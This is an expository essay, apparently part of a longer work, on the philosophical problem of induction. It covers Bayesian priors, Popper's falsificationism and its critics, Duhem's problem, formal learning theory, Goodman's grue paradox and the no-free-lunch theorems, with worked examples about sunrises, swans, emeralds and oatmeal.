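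Exchangeability can be hard to judge even in mathematics, where the facts cannot change. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. But the numbers they have checked are all smaller than the ones they haven't, and part of what they want to know is whether very large numbers behave like smaller ones.

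Exchangeability also doesn't guarantee that people will learn from experience. A gambler who is certain that a coin is fair regards its tosses as exchangeable, and after 1,000 heads he still gives the next head a probability of 1/2. If someone draws two balls without replacement from an urn holding one red and one black, the draws are exchangeable because both orders are equally probable, but after drawing red that person must expect black. De Finetti's theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires an infinite sequence, and the urn is empty after two draws. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved an approximate version for finite sequences that can be extended to much longer exchangeable ones.

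On de Finetti's view, the rules of probability require only that a person's opinions fit together, and no prior is unreasonable in itself. A forecast is justified only relative to the prior it started from. The philosopher Colin Howson compares this with deductive logic, and holds that inductive reasoning is justified "to the extent that it is sound, given appropriate premises". On this view, Bayes's method is a good way to work out what assumptions imply, but it cannot show that they were right.

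### Popper's ranking objection

Giving the law a positive prior does not answer another of Popper's objections, that evidence cannot change how a law ranks against a rival that fits the same record. Take the hypothesis that the sun will always rise, and a rival on which it rises every day until the end of 2100 and never again. Each entails every sunrise that people have seen so far. Bayes's theorem therefore divides both prior probabilities by the same number, the probability of that record, which makes both hypotheses more probable but keeps their ratio the same. If the first hypothesis was a thousand times as probable as its rival before anyone had seen a sunrise, it is still a thousand times as probable today.

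Popper called this result "shattering". His scientific example was the evidence about gravitation available in 1917, which he thought fitted Newton's theory and Einstein's equally well. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) restates the argument and concludes that probability cannot support induction at all. That conclusion is too strong, because the argument applies only to hypotheses that give the evidence the same probability. A thousand successes raised the probability of the exact law from 0.01 to 0.91, overtaking an alternative that had started at 0.99, because such a record was very improbable under the alternative. The two sunrise hypotheses also make different predictions for the first day of 2101. Until then, any preference for the first must come entirely from the prior, and people want to rely on forecasts before they can be tested.

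### The Popper-Miller argument

Popper and Miller (1983) went further in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, arguing that evidence never supports the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond that evidence. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, works through their proof with numbers that we can apply to the weather. Suppose the chance of rain both today and tomorrow is 0.3, of rain today only 0.2, of rain tomorrow only 0.2, and of no rain on either day 0.3. The chance of rain tomorrow is then 0.5, and it rises to 0.6 when we see rain today.

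Popper and Miller split the hypothesis "it rains tomorrow" into two claims that are together equivalent to it. One is "it rains today or tomorrow", which follows from the evidence that it rains today, so its probability rises from 0.7 to 1. The other is "it rains tomorrow or it does not rain today", which they took to contain everything in the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. Its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The rise of 0.3 and the fall of 0.2 leave the hypothesis 0.1 more probable overall. Since the evidence can never raise the probability of the second claim, they concluded that all probabilistic support is "purely deductive".

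Eells replies that support for a claim that follows from the evidence need not be purely deductive. Rain today makes "it rains today or tomorrow" certain, but logic does not determine how far its probability had to rise to reach 1. He changes the example so that the chance of rain tomorrow only is 0.4 and the chance of no rain is 0.1. The logical relations are the same and the probability of the second claim again falls by 0.2, but rain today now lowers the chance of rain tomorrow from 0.7 to 0.6. Logic alone therefore cannot explain why the evidence supports the hypothesis in one case but counts against it in the other.

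Most critics attack the way Popper and Miller divided the hypothesis. "It rains tomorrow" goes beyond today's rain, yet it follows from neither of the two claims alone. According to Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, Popper and Miller later conceded this point and challenged their critics to find a better account of what goes beyond the evidence. Others took up the challenge, but the proof needs the original division, which Popper and Miller can't defend after conceding the point.

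*Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* shows why the second claim loses probability. Popper and Miller sometimes count support as purely inductive only if the evidence and the claim share no consequences except logical truths. In that case, if the evidence were false, the claim would have to be true. A dry day today would have proved that "it rains tomorrow or it does not rain today", so seeing rain removes one way for the claim to be true. The proof's arithmetic is valid, but the claim is oddly chosen. This objection is much weaker than the ranking objection, which doesn't require dividing a hypothesis in a special way.

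### Possibility in place of probability

Some statisticians have tried to avoid priors by giving up ordinary probabilities for hypotheses. *Resolving the induction problem* (2020) proposes a measure of confidence that can reach certainty about a law after finitely many successes and drops to zero at the first failure. *From Hume to Jaynes* objects that this tells people when to act as if the law were true, without giving them a reason to believe it. The formula, as presented there, also sets no minimum number of successes, so a single sunrise would justify complete confidence that the sun will always rise.

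*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more cautious method. The possibility of a value of θ is the probability, if that value is true, of getting results that fit it no better than the actual results do. This probability is a p-value. A broader hypothesis is only as possible as the most possible value it includes, so many weakly supported values do not add up to strong support. The necessity of a hypothesis is 1 minus the possibility of its negation.

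After ten successes in ten trials, θ = 0.9 has a possibility of 0.42, and all values from about 0.96 to 1 have a possibility of 1. The hypothesis that θ is above 0.9 therefore has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.58. The exact law, θ = 1, also has a possibility of 1, but its necessity stays at zero however many sunrises we observe, because values just below 1 remain fully possible.

In return, the method has a guarantee that needs no prior. Whatever the true value of θ, the chance that the method assigns that value a possibility of 0.05 or less is at most 5 per cent, and the same holds for every other threshold. In the example, the values with a possibility above 0.05 run from 0.733 to 1. Someone who always reports such a range will miss the true value at most 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee also covers all true hypotheses about θ at once.

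Martin and colleagues also derive a single probability for tomorrow's sunrise by minimising the largest expected squared error that the possibilities allow. After ten sunrises, it lies between Laplace's 0.917 and the 0.955 given by a prior Jeffreys proposed in 1946 for use without prior information. They consider it an advantage that no one has to choose between these two priors, though a forecaster must still choose how to penalise errors. In answer to Popper and Miller, they point out that in their own framework the claim that supposedly goes beyond the evidence has the same necessity as the hypothesis, so evidence can raise that necessity.

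The guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and that θ never changes. Martin and colleagues say that comparing such a model with reality is a separate step, which they do not discuss. For the sunrise, most of Hume's problem lies in that step. No value of θ implies that the sun will rise until the end of 2100 and then stop, so the model excludes this hypothesis before any sunrise is observed, and the method cannot give it any possibility.

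### What a high posterior probability certifies

A posterior probability is the probability of a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. To see what a posterior of 0.91 could guarantee, imagine an inspector who tests 100,000 unrelated regularities 1,000 times each. Of these, 1,000 are exact laws, and the other 99,000 have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. All the exact laws will pass every test, and so will about 99 of the others. If the inspector declares every regularity with a perfect record to be an exact law, he will be right about 91 per cent of the time.

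If only one regularity in a million were an exact law, he would be right only about once in a thousand times, but his calculation would still give 0.91 if he kept the prior of 0.01. So he can trust the posterior as a success rate only if the prior matches how often exact laws occur among the regularities he tests. For the disease test, doctors could estimate the prior by counting earlier patients, but for the sunrise we would first have to decide which other regularities to count.

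A high posterior probability can even be worthless. Under Laplace's uniform prior, the claim that the sun will one day fail to rise has probability 1 before the first sunrise and after any number of them, even if the sun will in fact always rise. Martin and colleagues cite a similar but more general result, the "false confidence theorem", which states that ordinary posterior probabilities tend to be high for some false hypotheses.

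A certificate is more useful if we state which priors lead to the conclusion, because people can then check whether their own opinions qualify. After 1,000 successes, anyone who gave the exact law at least one chance in 1,000 beforehand, and spread the rest evenly over θ, must now think the law more likely than not. After Laplace's sunrises, a prior of slightly more than one in 1.8 million is enough. Someone who expected a strong tendency with about 1 per cent exceptions, as in the earlier example, would need to have given the law more than one chance in 12 to reach the same conclusion after 1,000 successes.

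## The swans: why general claims can be refuted but not verified

People who start from different prior probabilities can disagree about a law even after a long unbroken record, but a single exception settles the question for all of them. In January 1697 a Dutch expedition under Willem de Vlamingh found black swans on a river on the west coast of Australia. Europeans had known only white swans, and writers since the Roman poet Juvenal had used the black swan as an image of something extremely rare. The discovery refuted the claim that all swans are white, which centuries of seeing only white swans had not proved. Taleb later used the name Black Swan for a different idea, an unexpected event with large consequences.

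### What finite data can settle

If all swans are white, the next swan we see will be white. So if the next swan is black, not all swans are white. This deduction is valid and needs no uniformity principle. But even a million white swans do not imply that the rest are white, because the next one could be black. In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, the blogger vmasrani describes truth as flowing only from a general claim to its instances, while falsity can flow from an instance back to the claim.

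"Some swan is black" is the denial of "all swans are white", so one black swan verifies it, but no number of lakes without black swans can refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns. Failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

Both results assume an unlimited number of cases. If a lake has 40 swans and a warden can inspect each of them, "all the swans on this lake are white" can be verified as well as refuted.

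Some claims can be neither verified nor refuted. Suppose that allergists test peanut protein in doses of one milligram, half a milligram, a quarter, and so on. The claim that none of these doses is safe for everyone means that for every dose, at least one patient reacts. A reaction to one milligram does not verify this claim, because half a milligram may be safe. Finding 10,000 patients who tolerate half a milligram does not refute it, because the next patient may react. As long as there are always more patients and smaller doses to test, no finite amount of data can settle the claim.

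### Popper's conjectures and tests

Karl Popper concluded from the asymmetry that science can do without induction. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) describes how a scientist tests a theory, which she may have arrived at in any way, including by a lucky guess. She deduces predictions from the theory and statements about the particular situation, then compares them with what happens. If a prediction is false, she can deduce that something in the theory is false, just as we can for the swans. If it is true, she has only found no reason to discard the theory. Popper calls a theory corroborated when it has withstood severe tests and no better theory has replaced it, but he denies that its successes establish it as true "or even as merely 'probable'".

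A test is severe if the theory could easily fail it. Popper particularly favours predictions that contradict the currently accepted theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his favourite example, Einstein's prediction of how light bends near massive bodies. The prediction was very improbable under the physics accepted until then, but Arthur Eddington's observations confirmed it in 1919. For the claim that all swans are white, a voyage to a continent whose birds no European had described was a much better test than looking at another swan on the Thames, where everybody already expected swans to be white.

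Popper also wanted theories to be bold. "All swans are white" rules out more possible observations than "all European swans are white", so it is more informative and easier to test. But the wider claim cannot be more probable, since the European claim is true whenever the wider one is. Someone who wanted only high probability would therefore prefer cautious claims that tell us little. This is one reason Popper did not treat corroboration as a probability, besides his arguments about prior probabilities and evidence.

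Popper used the same idea to separate science from other subjects. On his view, a theory is scientific if some possible observation would contradict it. He thought psychoanalytic theories failed this standard because no human behaviour could contradict them, although he allowed that they might contain valuable suggestions. Philosophers who instead required verifiability faced the awkward result that "all swans are white" is meaningless by their standard.

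In practice, a refutation is less final than the logic alone would make it, because somebody must first accept the observation. A defender of white swans in 1697 could have replied that the sailors were lying, that the birds were dirty, or that a bird cannot be a swan unless it is white. Popper acknowledged that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", and he proposed rules to stop people from saving theories this way. For instance, scientists should treat a theory as refuted only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, and anyone who changes a definition must test the theory again as if it were new.

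We can be certain that if a report of a black swan is true, then not all swans are white. But we cannot deduce from this that the report is true, and a false report would not refute the general claim. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which follows agreed rules and can later be overturned.

### Duhem's problem: Uranus and Mercury

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a physical hypothesis in isolation. A theory yields a prediction only together with further assumptions, for instance about the instruments and what else could affect the result. If the prediction is false, we can deduce that at least one of the theory and the assumptions is false, but not which. We hardly notice this with swans because telling a bird's colour requires so few assumptions.

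In the early nineteenth century astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated. Their calculation assumed Newton's law of gravitation, the masses and positions of the known planets, the accuracy of older observations, and the absence of any other large body near Uranus. At least one of these assumptions had to be wrong. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law held exactly at such distances from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. In September 1846 Johann Galle searched near Le Verrier's position from the Berlin observatory and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of that position.

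Le Verrier then studied Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts slowly around the Sun over many orbits. In 1859 he reported that this point moved faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) per century. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that his new theory of gravitation accounts for the extra 43 arcseconds without another planet. The false assumption in Mercury's case was therefore Newton's law, whereas for Uranus it had been that there was no other planet.

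Astronomers could not have learned this from the failed predictions themselves, because both cases involved the same theory, a similar discrepancy and the same proposed remedy. Popper's answer was a rule that a scientist may add an assumption to save a theory only if it makes the whole system easier to refute. On this ground he approved of Pauli's exclusion principle, which concerns electrons in atoms. He rejected the hypothesis of FitzGerald and Lorentz that moving bodies contract, because he thought it served only to explain away one experiment. The rule can be hard to apply. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that the contraction hypothesis has testable consequences of its own.

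The Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses both satisfy Popper's rule, because astronomers could work out from each one where to point their telescopes. The rule therefore correctly permitted both, but astronomers could not use it to tell in advance which was true. It was more useful after the searches for Vulcan had failed, when some astronomers suggested that the missing matter was spread out as dust or as bodies too small to see, which is harder to test than the existence of a planet.

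Popper's other reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that repeated tests usually show which assumption is at fault, though we can never be certain. This is true of much scientific work. An astronomer who distrusts a telescope, for example, can point it at stars whose positions she knows. But saying "usually" means generalising from past successes in finding faults, and the astronomer's check assumes that a telescope that was accurate on those stars will also be accurate on Mercury. Refuting a scientific theory therefore involves some inductive reasoning. The refuter can certify only that T is false if A₁, …, Aₙ are true.

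### Salmon's objection: which theory to rely on next

Suppose a traveller can choose between two malaria drugs, one that has done well in 20 demanding trials and one that nobody has tested. Nobody has refuted the claim that the first drug works, or the claim that the second does. Wesley Salmon argued in 1981 that Popper cannot explain why the traveller should take the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strictly deductive method leaves all unrefuted hypotheses on an equal footing, even when they contradict one another.

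Popper would recommend the drug with the better record, because the claim that it works is better corroborated. Salmon replied that if success in past trials is a reason to expect success in the next patient, the traveller is reasoning inductively. If it is not, corroboration only describes the past and gives the traveller no reason to prefer either drug.

Popper argued that it is rational to act on the theory that has best survived tests and criticism, because we have nothing better to go on, but that we should not rely on it to succeed. This policy is sensible, but Popper did not explain why people who follow it should recover from malaria more often than people who take untested drugs.

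Popper later suggested that corroboration indicates how close a theory is to the truth, which he called its verisimilitude. On his definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false consequences without losing any true ones. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that this definition can never rank one false theory above another. Suppose there are nine swans on a frozen lake, and our theory is that there are eight. If we add the true claim that the lake is frozen, the new theory also has a false consequence that the old one lacked, "there are eight swans and the lake is frozen". Similarly, removing a false consequence removes a true one. Popper accepted the result and kept verisimilitude as an informal idea. Even a better definition would not have answered Salmon, since a theory that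 was close to the truth in past tests may still fail in the next case.

Popper accepted that simple inductive rules can work. In a passage that vmasrani quotes from *Realism and the Aim of Science*, he imagines a machine that observes steel and brass balls of various colours rolling out of a pipe. The machine counts the balls, forms hypotheses about their order and frequency, and discards the hypotheses that fail. It can learn these regularities because its designers built it for a world with regularities of that kind. Popper argues that we cannot find out by induction whether the conditions suit the inductive rule. He is probably right that no such investigation could be free of assumptions, but this supports Salmon's objection. The traveller must assume that the next case of malaria will be like those in the trials, and the fact that a hypothesis has survived attempts to refute it does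 not establish that.

Salmon's objection does not count against severe testing as a way to find errors. If the first drug had failed its trials, the traveller would have had good reason to avoid it. But that reason would also have depended on expecting the drug to keep failing.

### Claims about probability

The claim that a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads logically rules out no sequence of tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a million tails in a row are consistent with it. Their probability is 0.1 to the power of a million, which is extremely small but not zero. No sequence can verify the claim either, since a 90.001 per cent chance would give the same results almost the same probability. Most claims in medicine and genetics are of this kind, so a falsificationist who insisted on strict refutation would have to treat them as irrefutable.

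Popper held that scientists need a methodological rule for deciding when to reject a probability claim, and statistical tests provide one. Suppose a statistician decides in advance to toss a coin 100 times and to reject the claim that it is fair if she gets at most 39 heads or at least 61. If the tosses are independent, a fair coin gives such a result about 3.5 per cent of the time. By choosing the limits, she has therefore chosen how often she will wrongly reject fair coins. Researchers in many fields accept an error rate of 5 per cent, whereas particle physicists usually announce a new particle only after a result that would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million times. The right figure depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so logic does not determine it.

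Passing the test doesn't prove that a coin is fair, either. A coin with a 70 per cent chance of heads fails about 98 per cent of the time, but a coin with a 51 per cent chance fails only about 4 per cent of the time, hardly more often than a fair one. The statistician can conclude from a pass only that the coin is probably not one that nearly always fails, and even this requires some assumption about which coins she is likely to meet. Martin and colleagues note that statisticians use tests in the tradition of Jerzy Neyman only to decide whether to reject a hypothesis or tentatively accept it. These tests do not measure how strongly the data support the hypothesis.

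Popper's demand for reproducible effects makes sense here. If 1,000 laboratories each test a fair coin, about 35 will reject the hypothesis that it is fair. The chance that two independent tests both reject it is only about one in 800. Repeating the test makes a false alarm much rarer, though it doesn't turn the result into a strict refutation.

### Gold's theorem on learning from examples

Popper asked what a scientist may conclude after a test. In 1967 the American researcher E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner can be sure of eventually reaching the truth. His learner receives examples one at a time and guesses after each. It identifies the truth in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. The ornithologist does this if she answers "all ravens are black" until she sees an exception, and "not all ravens are black" from then on.

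Gold applied the idea to languages. He treated a language as a set of permitted sentences and supposed that a teacher eventually gives the learner every possible sentence, labelled "correct" or "incorrect". The learner can then list all the languages it considers possible and always guess the first one that agrees with the labels so far. If the true language first appears as number 57, every earlier language disagrees with it about at least one sentence. When the teacher labels that sentence, the learner discards the wrong language. So the learner reaches number 57 after finitely many examples and stays there. This is a mechanical form of Popper's method of conjecture and refutation, and it works for any collection of languages that the learner can list and check.

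The result changes if the learner hears only correct sentences. Suppose one language allows the word "very" at most once in a row, another at most twice, and so on for every number, and one more language has no limit. If the learner guesses that there is no limit when the true limit is three, no correct sentence will ever show the mistake. If it always guesses the lowest limit that fits the sentences it has heard, it learns every language that has a limit, but when there is no limit it keeps raising its guess forever.

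Gold proved that no cleverer strategy avoids the problem. For any learner that can learn each of the limited languages, a teacher can present sentences with at most one "very" until the learner guesses that the limit is one. The learner must eventually guess this, because that could be the true language. The teacher then adds sentences with two until the learner guesses two, then sentences with three, and so on. Every sentence of the unlimited language eventually appears in this sequence, yet the learner never stops changing its guess. The same argument applies to any collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one, which includes most of the standard classes that linguists and computer scientists study.

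Gold's theorem does not rule out children learning to speak from examples. Gold suggested that the possible human languages might form a narrower class, or that children get indirect corrections. The theorem also bears on whether anyone can build an automatic detector of false statements by language models.

Physicists face a similar task when they look for conservation laws, which explain why certain reactions between particles never occur. They can observe reactions, but no experiment can show that a reaction is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method by Oliver Schulte that always proposes laws that permit every observed reaction and rule out as many others as possible. Because observing some reactions implies that certain others are possible, the method changes its laws at most n times if there are n known particles. On the existing data, its laws permit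 exactly the same reactions as the standard theory of particle physics. The learner in Gold's example had no such limit on how often it might have to revise its guess.

### Which claims are decidable in the limit

The philosopher Kevin Kelly extended this approach from languages to hypotheses in general. He considered a question with several possible answers, exactly one of which is true. He proved that some method is sure to settle on the true answer if and only if each answer is equivalent to a list of refutable claims joined by "or". The list may be infinite, as long as we can number its items.

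The theorem covers claims that Popper's method cannot handle. Suppose we know that all but finitely many swans are the same colour, either black or white, and we want to know which. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions, and any other finite record is also consistent with both answers. Someone who keeps the hypothesis "all but finitely many swans are white" until the data contradict it will therefore keep it for ever, even if every swan she sees from now on is black.

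But the hypothesis is equivalent to "no swans are black, or at most one is, or at most two are", and so on, and each of these claims is refutable. So there must be a method that works. One such method is for the observer to change her answer whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans she has seen are the other colour. If white is the rule and there are only 50 black swans, then once she has seen 117 white swans, more than 70 per cent of those she has seen will be white, and this will stay true from then on.

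| Claim about an unlimited number of cases | Verifiable | Refutable | Decidable in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first swan we see is white | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some swan is black | Yes | No | Yes |
| All swans are white | No | Yes | Yes |
| Exactly two swans are black | No | No | Yes |
| All but finitely many swans are white, if we know that all but finitely many share one colour | No | No | Yes |
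| For every dose there is a patient who reacts | No | No | No |

The last claim is not decidable even in the limit. Suppose each test shows the smallest dose to which a patient reacts, and a method answers "some dose is safe" or "no dose is safe" after each patient. While the method answers "no dose is safe", new patients react only to doses that have already caused reactions. If this went on for ever, some smaller dose would be safe and the method would be wrong, so it must eventually change its answer. Each new patient then reacts to half the previous smallest dose. If this went on for ever, no dose would be safe, so the method must change back. Repeating these steps prevents any method that avoids both mistakes from ever settling on an answer.

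The allergists can still get a guarantee in one of the two cases. They can answer "no dose is safe" whenever a patient reacts to a smaller dose than anyone before, and "some dose is safe" at all other times. If some dose is safe, new records will eventually stop, and the allergists will settle on the right answer. If no dose is safe, they may keep switching between the two answers forever.

Probability claims need a weaker standard, because any sequence of coin tosses is possible. We can ask that a test's chance of giving the right answer approach 100 per cent as the sample grows. A test with a fixed error rate of 3.5 per cent doesn't meet this standard, because it rejects about 3.5 per cent of fair coins however many times the statistician tosses them. She must lower the error rate as she collects more data, but slowly enough that the test still becomes better at detecting unfair coins.

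### Being right without knowing it

The ornithologist may never learn that she has settled on the right answer about the ravens, and the same is true of swans. Suppose that after some number of white swans she received a signal that "all swans are white" was her final and correct answer. The next swan could still be black, and because she would have seen the same birds up to then, she would have received the same signal, which would have been wrong. A signal that was never wrong would verify the claim, and finite data cannot verify it.

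She can sometimes know that she has finished, for instance once she has seen a black swan. Deciding whether exactly two swans are black requires at most two changes of answer. She starts with "no", changes to "yes" at the second black swan, and changes back to "no" if she sees a third. She knows the answer only once she has seen the third. A method for deciding which colour has only finitely many exceptions may have to change its answer any number of times, so no number of changes shows that it has finished.

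Salmon also objected that a guarantee about the long run is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. Someone could predict a black swan every day for a million days, then start reasoning sensibly, and still settle on the truth. Learning theorists reply that a good method should also change its answer as seldom as possible. Someone who answers "some swan is black" after seeing only white ones must eventually give up that answer if no black swan appears, because all swans may be white. They may then have to return to it if a black swan turns up, which makes two changes. An ornithologist who answers "all swans are white" until she sees a black one changes her answer at most once. Until a black swan appears, then, a person who wants to avoid unnecessary changes may answer "all swans are white" or give no answer, but may not predict a black swan.

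This is a reason to prefer one method to another, but it does not make today's answer probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a disagreement about how far such results answer Hume. Colin Howson and others think the results fail to support any particular inductive inference, while Daniel Steel thinks they solve a significant part of the problem. Howson's side is right that they do not support a prediction about the ornithologist's next swan. Steel's claim is plausible for her choice of method, though her guarantee depends on which sequences of observations she considers possible. If swans could keep alternating between long runs of white and long runs of black, the 70 per cent rule might never settle on an answer.

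## Goodman's emeralds: why data alone do not pick out a pattern

Observation can refute a general claim, but many other claims will always fit everything seen so far and still disagree about what hasn't been seen. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used the example of emeralds to show how serious this problem is. Hume had asked what justifies us in expecting a pattern to continue, and Goodman added the question of which pattern to expect, which he called the "new riddle of induction". In the 1990s, computer scientists proved the no-free-lunch theorems, a mathematical counterpart to Goodman's riddle for programs that learn from data.

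### Green and grue

Goodman invented the word "grue", which we can define using a future date, say the start of 2101. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before then, or if it is blue and nobody does. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. If all emeralds are grue, those that people examine before 2101 are green and stay green, and the rest have been blue all along.

Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds and found every one green. Because they examined them before 2101, every one is also grue. Each emerald is therefore an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald that a miner digs up in 2101 will be green if the first claim is true and blue if the second is.

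*Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* shows that some generalisations get no support from their instances, as *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* explains, so it is a mistake to begin a logic of induction with the rule that instances support a generalisation. Another of Goodman's invented words is "grund", which applies to an object if someone examines it before the chosen date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is round. The same 1,000 emeralds are all grund, so under the rule they would also support the forecast that emeralds first examined from 2101 on will be round. With a suitable definition, we could use these emeralds to support any forecast.

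Probability theory does not help us choose between the two claims because, as with Popper's two hypotheses about the sunrise, the record does not change the ratio of their probabilities. Popper's method does not help either, since no emerald examined before 2101 can refute one claim without refuting the other.

Goodman used the word "bleen" to answer a common objection, that "grue" is a trick because its definition mentions a date. "Bleen" applies to things that are examined before 2101 and blue, or not examined before then and green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before 2101 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen", so for her "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. In 2101 we could still recognise a green emerald without knowing its history, while she would have to find out when an emerald was first examined to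 tell whether it was grue. "Green" is therefore easier to use, but that is no obvious reason for buried emeralds to be green.

### Entrenchment and natural properties

Goodman's own answer relied on how people have used words in the past. A word is entrenched if people have often used it, or another word for exactly the same things, to extend a claim from observed cases to unobserved ones. He held that when two claims fit the data but conflict, we should reject the one whose key word is much less entrenched. People have used "green" to make predictions for thousands of years and have hardly ever used "grue", so we should expect green emeralds.

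Entrenchment depends on how people speak, but the colour of an emerald does not. If our ancestors had used "grue", Goodman's rule would have led us to expect blue emeralds in 2101, although the emeralds themselves would have been the same. Even if "green" became entrenched because forecasts with it came true, that does not favour it over "grue", because all those successes came before 2101, when forecasts that emeralds would be grue would have been just as successful. Entrenched classifications can also be poor ones. People counted whales as fish for centuries, and zoologists were right to stop. Goodman's rule describes fairly well how careful people choose between forecasts, but it gives them no reason to think they are choosing the true one.

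The main rival answer is that the difference lies in the things themselves. W. V. O. Quine in 1969 and David Lewis in 1983 argued that some properties, the natural ones, mark real similarities and others do not. Two grue stones may not resemble each other in colour as two green stones do, since one can be green and the other blue. On this view we may extend claims about natural properties to new cases, and grue is not a natural property.

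This explains why green is a better property for induction whatever language people speak. But we still have to find out which properties are natural. Science is the best guide, but scientists arrived at their list by generalising from observations, all of which also fit grue-like rivals of their theories. Quine suggested that natural selection has given people a sense of similarity that suits the world, because animals with a bad one tended to die young. Even if he was right, natural selection has so far acted only before 2101, so it could not have favoured animals that sort things by green over animals that sort them by grue.

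A gemmologist can better support the claim that unexamined emeralds are green by using a local fact of the kind John Norton recommends. Emeralds are green because their crystals contain a little chromium or vanadium, and chemists know of no way the date of an examination could affect that. A sceptic can invent a grue-like chemistry in reply, but others can test the gemmologist's assumption in many minerals besides emeralds.

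### Three days of oatmeal

A preference for "green" over "grue" is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the data equally well. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s, which many people have taken to show that no bias is better than any other. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the result with the example of a person who eats oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, before tasting it, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only how it tasted on earlier days.

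Over three days there are eight possible histories. A predictor needs a guess for each of the seven records it might face: no earlier days, one day (T or N), or two days (TT, TN, NT or NN). With two possible guesses for each record, there are 2⁷, or 128, possible predictors. The table shows how many errors are made by three of them, all of which guess "tasty" on the first day.

| History | Always guess "tasty" | Guess the same as yesterday | Guess the opposite of yesterday |
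|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each predictor makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one, and so does each of the other 125. Whatever a predictor guesses on a given morning, the oatmeal can turn out either way, so the guess is right in one continuation and wrong in the other. Over three days, each of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong guesses therefore occurs in exactly one history, which gives the error counts above. Averaged over all eight histories, a predictor that learns from experience does no better than one that ignores it.

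Wolpert and Schaffer worked with classification, where a program learns to label cases by their features. Suppose each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, and these features determine whether it is tasty. There are then eight kinds of bowl, and someone who has tasted six can still label the other two in four ways. Whichever way they choose, both labels are right under one of the four possible truths, one label is right under two, and neither is right under the last. The two untasted kinds are like the emeralds that nobody will examine before 2101, because the data fit every possible claim about them.

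Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Programmers often use cross-validation, trying several methods on part of the data and choosing the one that does best on the rest. If Wolpert is right, they would be just as justified in choosing the one that does worst.

### What equal weights assume

The average in the table gives every history the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. After two tasty mornings, only TTT and TTN remain possible. If they are equally probable, the chance of a third tasty morning is 1/2, the same as for the first. It would still be 1/2 after a thousand tasty mornings. The oatmeal then behaves like a fair coin, so it is no surprise that no method can predict it.

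Laplace's uniform prior gives very different results, even though it also sounds neutral. It gives equal weight to every possible chance of a tasty bowl, rather than to every history. TTT and NNN then have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six histories have 1/12 each. Applied to the table, these weights give an expected number of errors over three days of about 1.17 for someone who guesses the same as yesterday, 1.5 for someone who always guesses "tasty", and about 1.83 for someone who guesses the opposite of yesterday. Whether all predictors do equally well therefore depends on the weights.

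Wolpert anticipated this reply. He argued that we could just as well change the weights to favour any other predictor, and that people who use an algorithm must show that the real weights favour theirs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify his equal weights too, and has not. They also doubt that it makes sense to give possible worlds objective chances. Their answer convincingly shows that the theorem gives no reason to believe all methods are equally good, but it does not address Hume's problem, since users still cannot prove that their method is better.

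According to a weaker theorem that does not use weights, any method that predicts from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves results of this kind for methods of predicting an endless sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose a method succeeds on a sequence if it makes no errors after some point. We can then reconstruct any sequence on which it succeeds from the method and the finite stretch before that point. There are only as many finite stretches as there are whole numbers, but there are more endless sequences than whole numbers. So each method fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. This does not show that anyone is likely to meet a sequence on which a sensible method fails, because the number of sequences does not determine how often each one occurs.

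### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis class

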